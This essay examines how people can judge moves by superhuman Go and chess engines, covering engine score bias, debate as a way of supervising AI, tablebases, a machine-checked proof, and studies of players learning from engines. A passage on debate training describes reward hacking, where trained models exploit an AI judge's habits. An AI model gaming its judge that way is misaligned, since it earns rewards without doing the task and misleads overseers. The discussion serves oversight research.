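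Even 9,800 games would only measure how a move affects the win rate of the players who played them. If the move lowers their win rate by two percentage points, players of a different strength might still win more often with it. Under perfect play, no move can lower the chance of winning by two percentage points, because a komi of 7.5 rules out ties and a move either turns a won game into a lost one or leaves the result unchanged.

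A win can also come directly from an error. Deep Blue's 45.Ra6 in game 2 gave up most of its advantage, but Kasparov resigned in reply.

### The machine's own score and log

An engine's score can draw on millions of games of self-play, so a high score for a strange move is some evidence that positions like the one it leads to tend to be good. A high score also makes it less likely that the move was a slip of the hand.

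But the score comes from the same program that chose the move. If the value network overrates a certain kind of position, the search will favor moves that lead to such positions, and the chosen move will score well even if it is an error. For example, AlphaGo's estimate stayed high after its mistake in game 4.

Choosing the highest score makes this worse. Suppose, with invented figures again, that ten moves each have a true 50% chance of winning, and that each estimate is independently four points too high or four points too low, with equal probability. The engine picks the move with the highest estimate. At least one estimate will be too high in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, so the engine will nearly always report 54% for a move whose true chance is 50%. A longer search re-examines the highest-rated moves and removes some of this bias, but it can't correct an error that the evaluation repeats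 throughout that part of the tree.

An outsider can test an engine's scores by collecting all the positions it gave a 70% chance of winning and counting how many it went on to win. If it won about 70% of them, the scores are trustworthy on average. They may still be badly wrong about unusual positions, which are the subject of most disputes about brilliant moves.

The log adds the lines of play behind the score, which other people can check. Like Deep Blue's logs, it is better evidence of who or what chose a move than of whether the move was good. It can expose a fault, such as the bug behind 44...Rd1, but knowing whether the search worked correctly isn't enough to tell whether the move was good.

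### A stronger engine

A stronger engine is more useful because it makes fewer errors and can evaluate the position without having chosen the move itself. KataGo's evaluation did more to settle the argument about move 37 than anything people said in 2016. That evaluation isn't proof, though, because a stronger engine can still be wrong.

Strong Go programs can still make surprisingly basic errors. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine repeatedly beat leading programs by slowly surrounding a large group of their stones while playing elsewhere as a distraction. Researchers had found this plan by training another program to look for weaknesses.

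Chess engines have misjudged some positions with very few pieces. *Rook versus Bishop* (Müller and Haworth, 2013) discusses an ending from a 1989 game in which White had a rook and two pawns against a bishop and two pawns. Jonathan Hawkins pointed out in 2012 that White wins. The accepted theory had been that Black could set up a fortress, a position the stronger side cannot break into, and Müller, a grandmaster who specialises in endings, had often said so.

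One way for White to win is to exchange a pair of pawns with 53.a4. The move looks wrong because the side trying to win usually wants to keep its pawns, and the exchange leaves White with only one. White then needs up to 73 more moves to give checkmate. Müller and Haworth report that engines of the time could not find this win without a database of solved endings. An expert who flagged 53.a4 as a mistake in 2013 could therefore have checked it with a very strong engine without learning that it wins.

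### Playing out the disputed line

People who can't judge a move can often judge the position it leads to. The simplest test is to see whether a strong opponent can punish the move.

This differs from relying on the result of one game because, in analysis, the opponent can concentrate on the disputed move and both sides can take moves back. AlphaGo had one chance to answer Lee's wedge in game 4, whereas Redmond and DeepMind's researchers could return to the position as often as they liked before deciding that the wedge did not work.

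Finding a refutation is stronger evidence that a move was an error than failing to find one is evidence that the move was good. If a quiet move may have lost only a little, testing it by playing out the position takes thousands of games.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this way of testing a Go move into a proposal for supervising AI. They point out that only someone about as strong as AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, can judge one of its moves from the move alone. But another copy of AlphaZero can show the best reply, and the two copies can keep answering each other until the game ends. A beginner who can count the score can then see which side won.

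"AI safety via debate" proposes having two AI systems debate a question before a human judge, with each system trained to win. Each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which system said the most true and useful things. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, for example, the other can object that the passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that there is an express service. The judge has to assess these points but doesn't have to think of them.

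The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues use a debate about prime numbers to show why this might be true. Suppose one debater, Alice, says that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. Bob, her opponent, makes her split the total between the numbers below 500,000 and the rest. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers must be wrong, and Bob points to it. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. To settle the debate, the judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

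In the mathematical version, a simple procedure H replaces the human judge, and the answer to a question q is yes if

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

Alice chooses x₀ and x₂, and Bob chooses x₁, so they alternate like the two sides in a chess search. With only one adviser, the formula is the much weaker "there is an x₀ such that H(q, x₀) = yes", which works only if the judge can check the adviser's answer directly. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

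Real debaters aren't perfect, and Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. In their own small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters arguing for different digits chose the pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, whereas a debater using words can say something false.

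### Newer tests of debate

Experiments suggest that debate helps some judges and not others. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, one of them true, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person said which answer they believed, read one debate and then answered again.

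Among people who read debates, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single adviser, who might be defending either answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the people who read debates started below 50%, and their accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had only confused them into guessing. After reading the debates, more than two in five still chose the wrong answer.

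Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgments in a weighted vote. AI judges weaker than the debaters mostly did not improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Adding the critic helped in three of the five model pairings tested, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead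 of testing them.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. Similarly, for move 79 in Seoul, one concrete reply, L10, was more useful than general discussion. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

In the pairings that improved, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many right answers as before. That gain is useful but would do little to solve the false-alarm problem. If the experts in the opening example caught 90% of the strong program's errors instead of 80%, the share of their flags that were correct would rise only from about 25% to 27%. Raising fewer false alarms would increase that share much more.

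Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker AI judge with fixed settings supplied the rewards for training a stronger model. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task well, for instance by exploiting the judge's habits. Carro and colleagues describe the work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. They also cite an experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A debater that wins this way is like a chess player whose unsound sacrifice succeeds because the opponent can't find the refutation.

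### Exhaustive proof

Endgame databases contain the exact result of every chess position with at most seven pieces, counting the kings, so nobody has to rely on a player's or an engine's opinion of these positions.

A program builds an endgame tablebase by working backwards from checkmate. It lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces and marks the checkmates as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if any move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark nothing more, and the remaining positions are draws. The database holds v\*, the value under perfect play, which engines can only estimate for positions outside the database.

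In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz wrote that a king and two bishops usually beat a king and knight, but not if the defender can reach a position like one they published. Every authority since then had agreed, according to *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), an article in the chess endings magazine EG. An endgame database overturned that verdict in 1983.

The magazine's editor, John Roycroft, had come close to correcting them in 1972. He showed that the bishops could force the defender out of the corner, but thought the defender could probably set up the same position in another corner. Ken Thompson then worked out the whole ending with his chess machine Belle and found that the bishops win except in some positions with a quick draw, although the win can take 66 moves.

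In the hardest phase, the side with the bishops makes about 23 moves that EG says were in no book and sometimes showed "excruciating slowness and mystery". Experts judging by appearance would probably have called several of them aimless, but the database shows that each one keeps the win. Nine years later, grandmaster Jan Timman used published computer analysis of this ending to prepare for the resumption of a game against Jonathan Speelman, and *A Database as a Second* reports that he won.

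Even a database can mislead someone who overlooks which rules it uses. Müller and Haworth note that Thompson's result ignores the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A win that takes 66 moves without a capture may therefore be only a draw in a tournament. They also mention that an early six-piece database contained a few errors in rare positions. Roycroft accepted Thompson's result, but he was right to warn his readers not to trust computers blindly in unexplored territory.

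The larger problem is that exhaustive databases cover so few positions. The position in which Kasparov resigned game 2 had far too many pieces for one, and no database covers the middle of a full-sized Go game. None of the disputed moves in New York or Seoul has an exhaustive proof of its value.

### A proof that experts did not have to like

Mathematics has another way to reach certainty, which doesn't require listing every case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

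No mathematician could have read all that in a day. If a referee wrongly objected to 5% of the lines, as the invented experts did with sound moves, there would be 850,000 false alarms. Yet in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct on 21 November. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

They checked four things. First, the statement in Mathlib had to say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had already vetted it. Second, Alpöge's files had to compile without errors, and dozens of people confirmed that they did. Third, the final theorem had to be exactly the one in Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that it was. Fourth, the proof had to be valid, and several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

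The communities also guarded against deliberate deception. They ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere. Two of the checkers have been mathematically proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Kasparov had no comparable safeguard in 1997, when IBM controlled both the machine and its records.

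In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate check he ran on his university's computers. All 175,187 files compiled, the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independently written checker found no error in nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems. His explanation of the proof in ordinary mathematical language had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was still incomplete.

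Experts therefore knew that the proof was correct before they could follow it. A step could look ugly or pointless to them, as long as it followed from earlier ones. They still had to judge the statement of the theorem, because a checker can't tell whether a formal sentence means what people think it means. But that statement is short enough for people to examine properly.

### Where there is neither a final score nor a proof checker

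A beginner can read the count of territory that settles a game of Go, but most questions people would like to ask a very capable machine are harder to settle. The journalist in Seoul who asked about a medical system that gives strange advice gave a good example. Doctors can debate a treatment, with or without AI systems to argue each side, but somebody still has to decide which argument was better, and that person's judgement was already in doubt.

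The patient's recovery is a poor substitute for a score. A patient may recover despite bad treatment, and no one can treat the same patient 9,800 times in each of two ways. Doctors can compare treatments across thousands of different patients, but such a trial measures the average effect, and the machine may have recommended an unusual treatment because this patient isn't average.

There is also usually no answer key for testing the judges. In the opening example, experts catch 80% of errors and flag 5% of sound moves, but those rates were assumed. Measuring the real rates requires knowing which moves were errors. Stronger engines have since provided a rough answer for Go. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic problems because they could check the solutions, and they say their findings have yet to be tested in fields such as the design of scientific experiments. Without an answer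 key, experts who object to a machine's advice can't tell whether four in five of their objections are right or only one in four.

Experts can still check parts of a machine's advice. A recommendation may rest on a calculation they can repeat, a quotation they can look up or a prediction that will soon come true or fail. A critic can look for the weakest of these, as Bob did with Alice's count of the primes. Alice's total could be wrong only if one of its parts was wrong, but a treatment plan can get every fact right and still give too much weight to one of them. In that case, doctors must once again compare their judgement with the machine's.

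## Can experts learn to understand moves they first misread?

Experts might learn to understand a stronger machine's moves that they could not follow at first. KataGo's main developer thinks professionals today may have different instincts about a move like move 37, because they have trained with engines and played against opponents who did the same. Go professionals certainly play more like engines than they did in 2016, but it is harder to tell whether they understand the new moves or have only learned which ones engines rate highly.

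The most direct attempt to teach experts a machine's ideas comes from chess.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and to teach them to some of the world's best players. The final version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), gives move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had.

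AlphaZero's network turns every chess position into long lists of numbers, up to 16,384 of them in the layers that Schut and colleagues studied. They wanted to know which of these numbers distinguish the plans AlphaZero chooses from the ones it rejects. For each plan, they compared the positions along the chosen line, z⁺, with those along an inferior line, z⁻, and looked for a list of weights, v, such that

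v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the plan

Here v · z means multiplying each number in the position by its weight and adding up the results. Among the lists that met this condition, they looked for the one with the smallest total weight, which sets most weights to zero and keeps the concept simple. (Where a plan works by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.)

Suppose each position is described by just three numbers, which are invented here for illustration. The positions in the chosen line are (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 2), and those in the rejected line are (2, 1, 4) and (3, 2, 5). The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 6 for the chosen line, and 1 and 2 for the rejected line. Whatever the second number represents is a candidate for the idea behind the plan, although nobody has yet identified it.

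Many of the candidate concepts were familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first checked whether an early version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. This version agreed with the finished program on less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

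Schut and colleagues also filtered the concepts for novelty. They tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's own games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1%. At these rates, fewer than 20 in every 1,000 concepts would survive both filters. A concept that passes the novelty test is less typical of human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, but a human may still have had the idea before.

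Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts from puzzles. Each player first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

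| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the results are less clear for individual concepts. Scores rose on eight of the 13, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant. A cruder check gives weaker evidence. If the teaching had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would still have improved about 5% of the time.

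The more serious problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group of grandmasters who spent the same time on unrelated AlphaZero positions, although they made that comparison for the AI student. The players may simply have learned to expect strange moves and look for them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think that such experienced players already look for unusual ideas. They also mention that some puzzles may have been harder than others, and they call the study a proof of concept.

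### A strange move with a reason

One of the puzzles shows what learning such a move can involve. The grandmaster played the natural 9.Be3, which brings the bishop towards the centre. AlphaZero preferred 9.Bg5, which attacks nothing important and lets Black chase the bishop away with a pawn. After 9...h6 10.Be3, the bishop is on the square the grandmaster chose, and White seems to have gained nothing.

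But Black's pawn now stands on h6, which weakens his king's protection. AlphaZero's line continues 10...O-O (castling) 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4. White has given up a queen for a bishop and a knight, together worth about three pawns less. Schut and colleagues say that White is better in this position, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

A commentator who saw only 9.Bg5 could easily take it for a waste of time. Someone who knows about the pawn can explain the move in two sentences and predict that the sacrifice would fail without it.

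The general idea was harder to explain. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and called the idea useful but "not natural". The grandmaster may have learned something that neither the player nor the researchers could put into words.

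### What happened to professional Go

The evidence from Go covers far more people, but nobody assigned them to a lesson. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, studied 30,995 games between 357 Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. For each of about 1.36 million moves, they had an engine choose its own move in the same position, and then calculated

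gap = engine's evaluation after its own move − engine's evaluation after the human's move

If the engine estimates the player's chance of winning at 55% after its own choice of move and 52% after the professional's, the gap is three percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points and the median about 1.7, so a minority of large errors accounted for much of the loss.

Shin and colleagues compared professionals' decisions across three periods. Before March 2016, players had no superhuman engine to learn from. From then until October 2017, they could study the moves AlphaGo had played but could not use it to analyze other moves. After that, they could use free engines such as Leela Zero, which showed the chance of winning after each possible move and its predicted replies. Decisions improved meaningfully only in the last period. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from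 seeing a machine's reasoning but learned little from its moves alone.

I think the dates support a slightly different conclusion. A free engine shows its expected lines, but it also lets professionals test ideas as often as they like and find out immediately which are bad. KataGo's developer believes this rapid, consistent feedback has helped players more than any big change in strategy. Whether the lines or the feedback helped more, we would expect players to improve once they had engines at home.

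Access to an engine seems to have mattered. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), a study of decisions by elite chess players, cites a later comparison by Shin's group between Go professionals serving in the Korean army and their peers outside it. Those in the army could not use the new engines and did not improve significantly, whereas their peers did. Military service might also have left them less time to practise, but the contrast makes it less likely that all professionals were getting better for some other reason. The study also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of Go players' decisions rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players improving considerably more.

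In a 2023 PNAS paper, Shin's group added a measure of novelty. According to Bilalić and colleagues' summary, greater novelty was associated with better decisions after the new engines arrived. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Lanctot credits the improvement to the machine's creative moves. That may be right, but an association can't prove it. Players who studied hard with an engine would have learned new moves and also corrected old mistakes, and the corrections could explain much of the improvement.

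### Did they understand the moves or copy them?

The gap that Shin and colleagues measured can't be used to tell understanding from copying. They also used it to detect a professional who had cheated with an engine during a match. A cheat who copies every engine move would have a gap of zero without understanding any of the moves. Memorising the openings the engine usually plays is legal and also narrows the gap somewhat.

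Human players show signs of copying machines. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a replay of 300 years of human Go games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Over that period, humans chose the same move as the program more and more often, with a steep increase from 2017, when such a program became public. One average amateur says players at his level dropped several standard sequences because they heard the sequences were now bad, though they lack the skill to see why.

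Go players also copied authorities before there were strong engines. In 1996, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, criticised a particular eighth move that had been growing in popularity and had a respectable record of wins. The move soon vanished from professional play (Beheim, 2025, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*).

Beheim examined 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found only a modest disturbance in openings. The mix of first and second moves changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change then returned to its level before AlphaGo. The first 50 moves formed no new families of openings. If professionals had mainly memorised new openings, one might expect those openings to have taken over, so these results count against copying. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because engines may have rated highly many openings that people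 already played, and the method could miss a change in the timing of a single move.

Evidence from later in the game is more useful because positions there rarely repeat, so players can't rely on memorised sequences for long. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They used KataGo to predict who would own each point, then added a stone at random and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. They repeated this many times to build a network of links between parts of the board. They call the network's overall strength strategic tension, which is high when one move can affect several distant fights.

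Professionals since 2016 have played games with more of this tension than earlier professionals did, close to the level found in engines' games. General improvement can't easily explain the rise, because tension falls as players get stronger. Beginners create a great deal of it by fighting at close quarters all over the board. Modern professionals also haven't just copied where engines put their stones. A mixed group of tournament programs played moves that were further apart and less often in contact with enemy stones, but professionals have shifted slightly toward moves that are closer together and more often in contact.

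This suggests that professionals learned when to leave a fight unresolved and can apply that in new positions. But the rise began around 2008, years before any engine could beat a top professional. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with early programs such as Crazy Stone. That seems doubtful, because professionals had little reason to imitate a weaker player. Some of the change may have happened without AI.

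The professionals have not fully mastered the style either. In balanced positions, their error rate rises steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the engines' error rate seems to stay low. A player can learn from an engine that leaving several groups unsettled is good and still be unable to handle the fights that result.

### Can anyone explain a move like 37?

The person who offered money for an explanation of move 37 suspected that people could understand most machine strategies with enough effort. They expected understanding to grow fairly smoothly with time spent, even in very difficult fields. A 30-minute video can give a viewer a rough idea of a quantum computing algorithm that the viewer could never have invented. Their other example was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 and gave supporting characters more resources early in the game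 than human teams usually did. Anyone who plays Dota can understand that description. Move 37 was the closest thing they knew to a counterexample, and they were willing to study it for up to eight hours.

KataGo's developer doubts that the eight hours would help much, because he thinks nobody can usefully put into words the broad, long-term judgment behind the move. A commentator can always say that the stone works with distant stones and faces the centre, but the developer thinks such explanations are more likely to satisfy curiosity than to teach anything. He doesn't consider the move mysterious, since top professionals have similar intuitions that strong amateurs lack, and they too acquired them mostly by practice.

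Part of this disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. Kierulf's account of move 37, in which it justified AlphaGo's earlier stones at the top of the board, helps a reader understand the move's purpose. It doesn't help the reader choose between P10 and a point on the other side of the board that another engine rated slightly higher. The explanation of 9.Bg5 is much more precise, because moving one black pawn back a square changes the evaluation. Sharp chess positions often depend on a detail like this. A quiet Go position may depend on dozens of small advantages, none decisive, and a complete list would be accurate but useless to a player with a minute to move.

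So the optimist is probably right about moves like 9.Bg5, and the developer is probably right about moves like move 37. The results fit both views, because the grandmasters improved after seeing AlphaZero's lines, which are a kind of explanation, but nobody explained the concept to them in words.

Even correct lines may not help weaker players. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engines often recommend sequences that most players, especially non-experts, cannot follow. *AI Finds A Way* is more hopeful, because newer models can explain their choices in English. These explanations are easier to read, but they could still give the wrong reason or be too vague to help with the next position.

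The optimist also described a good test, though they thought it would be hard to make. After studying the explanation, they wanted to look at several similar Go boards, identify those where a move like 37 would be good, point to the right spot and explain why. An experiment could use such boards to compare three groups of equally strong players. One group would read explanations of quiet engine moves, another would spend the same time guessing such moves and seeing only the engine's scores, and a control group would study unrelated positions. The strange move would have to be a mistake on some test boards, so that players who had merely learned to expect strange moves would have no advantage.

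The results would favour the optimist if the readers clearly beat the control group and did at least as well as those who practised, especially if their reasons matched the boards on which the move worked. The developer's view would gain support if only practice helped and the players who improved either could not say what they were looking for or gave reasons that fitted the bad boards just as well. Researchers could also test the players' reasons by changing one feature of a position. A player who says that a move works because of a certain stone should change their mind when that stone is removed, if the engine's evaluation of the move changes too.

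Schut and colleagues suggest improving their experiment in a different way, by letting the grandmasters try out their moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. This would probably teach them more, since they could find out why their own choice was worse. But it would also combine explanation with practice, so a better score would not show which had helped.
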